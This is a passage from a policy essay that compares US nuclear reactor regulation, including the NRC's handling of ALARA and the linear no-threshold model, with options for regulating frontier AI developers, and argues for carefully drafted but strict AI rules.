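Removing the duty has taken much longer. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to stop basing its rules on the linear no-threshold model. The petitioners also argued that small doses of radiation are good for people, which no major scientific advisory body supported. The NRC rejected the petitions six years later. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider its use of the model and gave it 18 months to finish revising its regulations. In July 2026 Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 31 December as the planned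 date for the final radiation rule, more than a month after the deadline.

The rest of the NRC's rules are changing slowly too. A 2019 law required new rules for advanced reactors, and the NRC finished them in March 2026, more than a year ahead of the legal deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society (2026). The first major change to reactor regulations under Trump's order came only in October (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). By contrast, the Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, dropped ALARA in 2025 without asking for public comment.

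Slow change has some advantages. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, quotes several experts who think the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is going too far. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wants it to improve the principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which he says already lets companies weigh safety against cost. Kathryn Higley, who heads a council of radiation experts, points out that workers' average dose has stayed well below the legal limit with ALARA in place. She thinks the United States may need a lower limit if it abandons ALARA.

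An expiry date makes a bad rule easier to remove. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* explains that several NRC regulations will expire in January 2027 unless certain conditions are met, and that some future ones will last no more than five years. An AI law could expire after two or three years, because AI changes faster than nuclear technology. But the industry could then get rid of a good law just by persuading Congress not to renew it.

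In its proposal, the NRC cites global competition in AI as a reason for "urgent action", and Trump wants to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. This suggests a government will loosen long-standing safety rules when it believes it is in a race. Strict rules on frontier AI developers would face the same pressure from the start.

Defending the old reactor rules to slow AI would achieve little in the next few years. No small modular reactor yet operates commercially in the United States (Udinmwen 2026, *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*). Developers who need power sooner are already building gas-fired plants, as SpaceX plans to do at Starbase, so blocking reactors would mostly mean burning more gas.

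### Where the comparison fails

Utilities could easily give up on reactors because they could burn coal instead. A frontier developer has no substitute for a better model and expects enormous profits from one, so it would tolerate far higher costs. Suppose a rule doubled the price of compute and developers bought half as much. If the amount they could buy still grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, they would reach any given level of compute about nine months late. If compute accounts for half of AI progress, the frontier would be delayed by about four and a half months. That is a longer delay than most of the measures discussed so far would cause, but far shorter than the decades that American utilities went without ordering a reactor.

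The rules that did the most damage to nuclear projects changed during construction. Reactors took many years to build, so new requirements could easily arrive before they were finished. A training run usually takes months, so a developer can often finish one before new rules arrive. Data centres take longer to build, so they are more exposed to changing rules.

AI is also much easier to move than nuclear power. A reactor has to be connected to the grid it supplies, but a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. American reactor rules controlled which reactors Americans lived near, but under an American AI law, Americans could still use, or be threatened by, models trained elsewhere.

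AI systems also differ from reactors in that they already help to build their successors, so a regulator has less time to notice and correct a mistake. The NRC took about seven years to write its rules for advanced reactors. If AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year for that long, it would increase about 600-fold. An AI regulator working at the NRC's pace would finish its rules long after developers had replaced the models they were written for.

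These differences make it harder to slow AI with rules like those for reactors. But AI could also justify much stricter rules, because advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival, while even the worst reactor accident would do limited harm. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl may eventually kill several thousand people, or several tens of thousands by higher estimates. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save about 800,000 lives on average. Germany's phase-out, at 1,100 deaths a year, would take more than 700 years to cause that many deaths.

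Caution that was excessive for reactors could therefore be insufficient for AI, provided the rules actually reduce the risk. Carlsmith accepts that governments may regulate nuclear power too heavily, but argues that companies whose mistakes could kill everyone should still have to meet at least as high a standard. Before proceeding, they would have to make a safety case, a detailed argument backed by evidence that their system is safe, and have a neutral third party certify that it met clear standards. He calls this "vastly more than AI companies currently need to do".

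AI is regulated far less strictly than nuclear power. An American utility needs the NRC's permission to build and run a reactor, and must show that its design can withstand accidents that will probably never happen. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers can train and release a model without anyone's approval. Lawmakers could demand much more of them without coming close to nuclear regulation. The history of ALARA, the rule that radiation exposure be kept "as low as reasonably achievable," is a better argument for careful drafting than for leaving AI alone. A law that requires developers to reduce risk should also specify how much reduction is enough.
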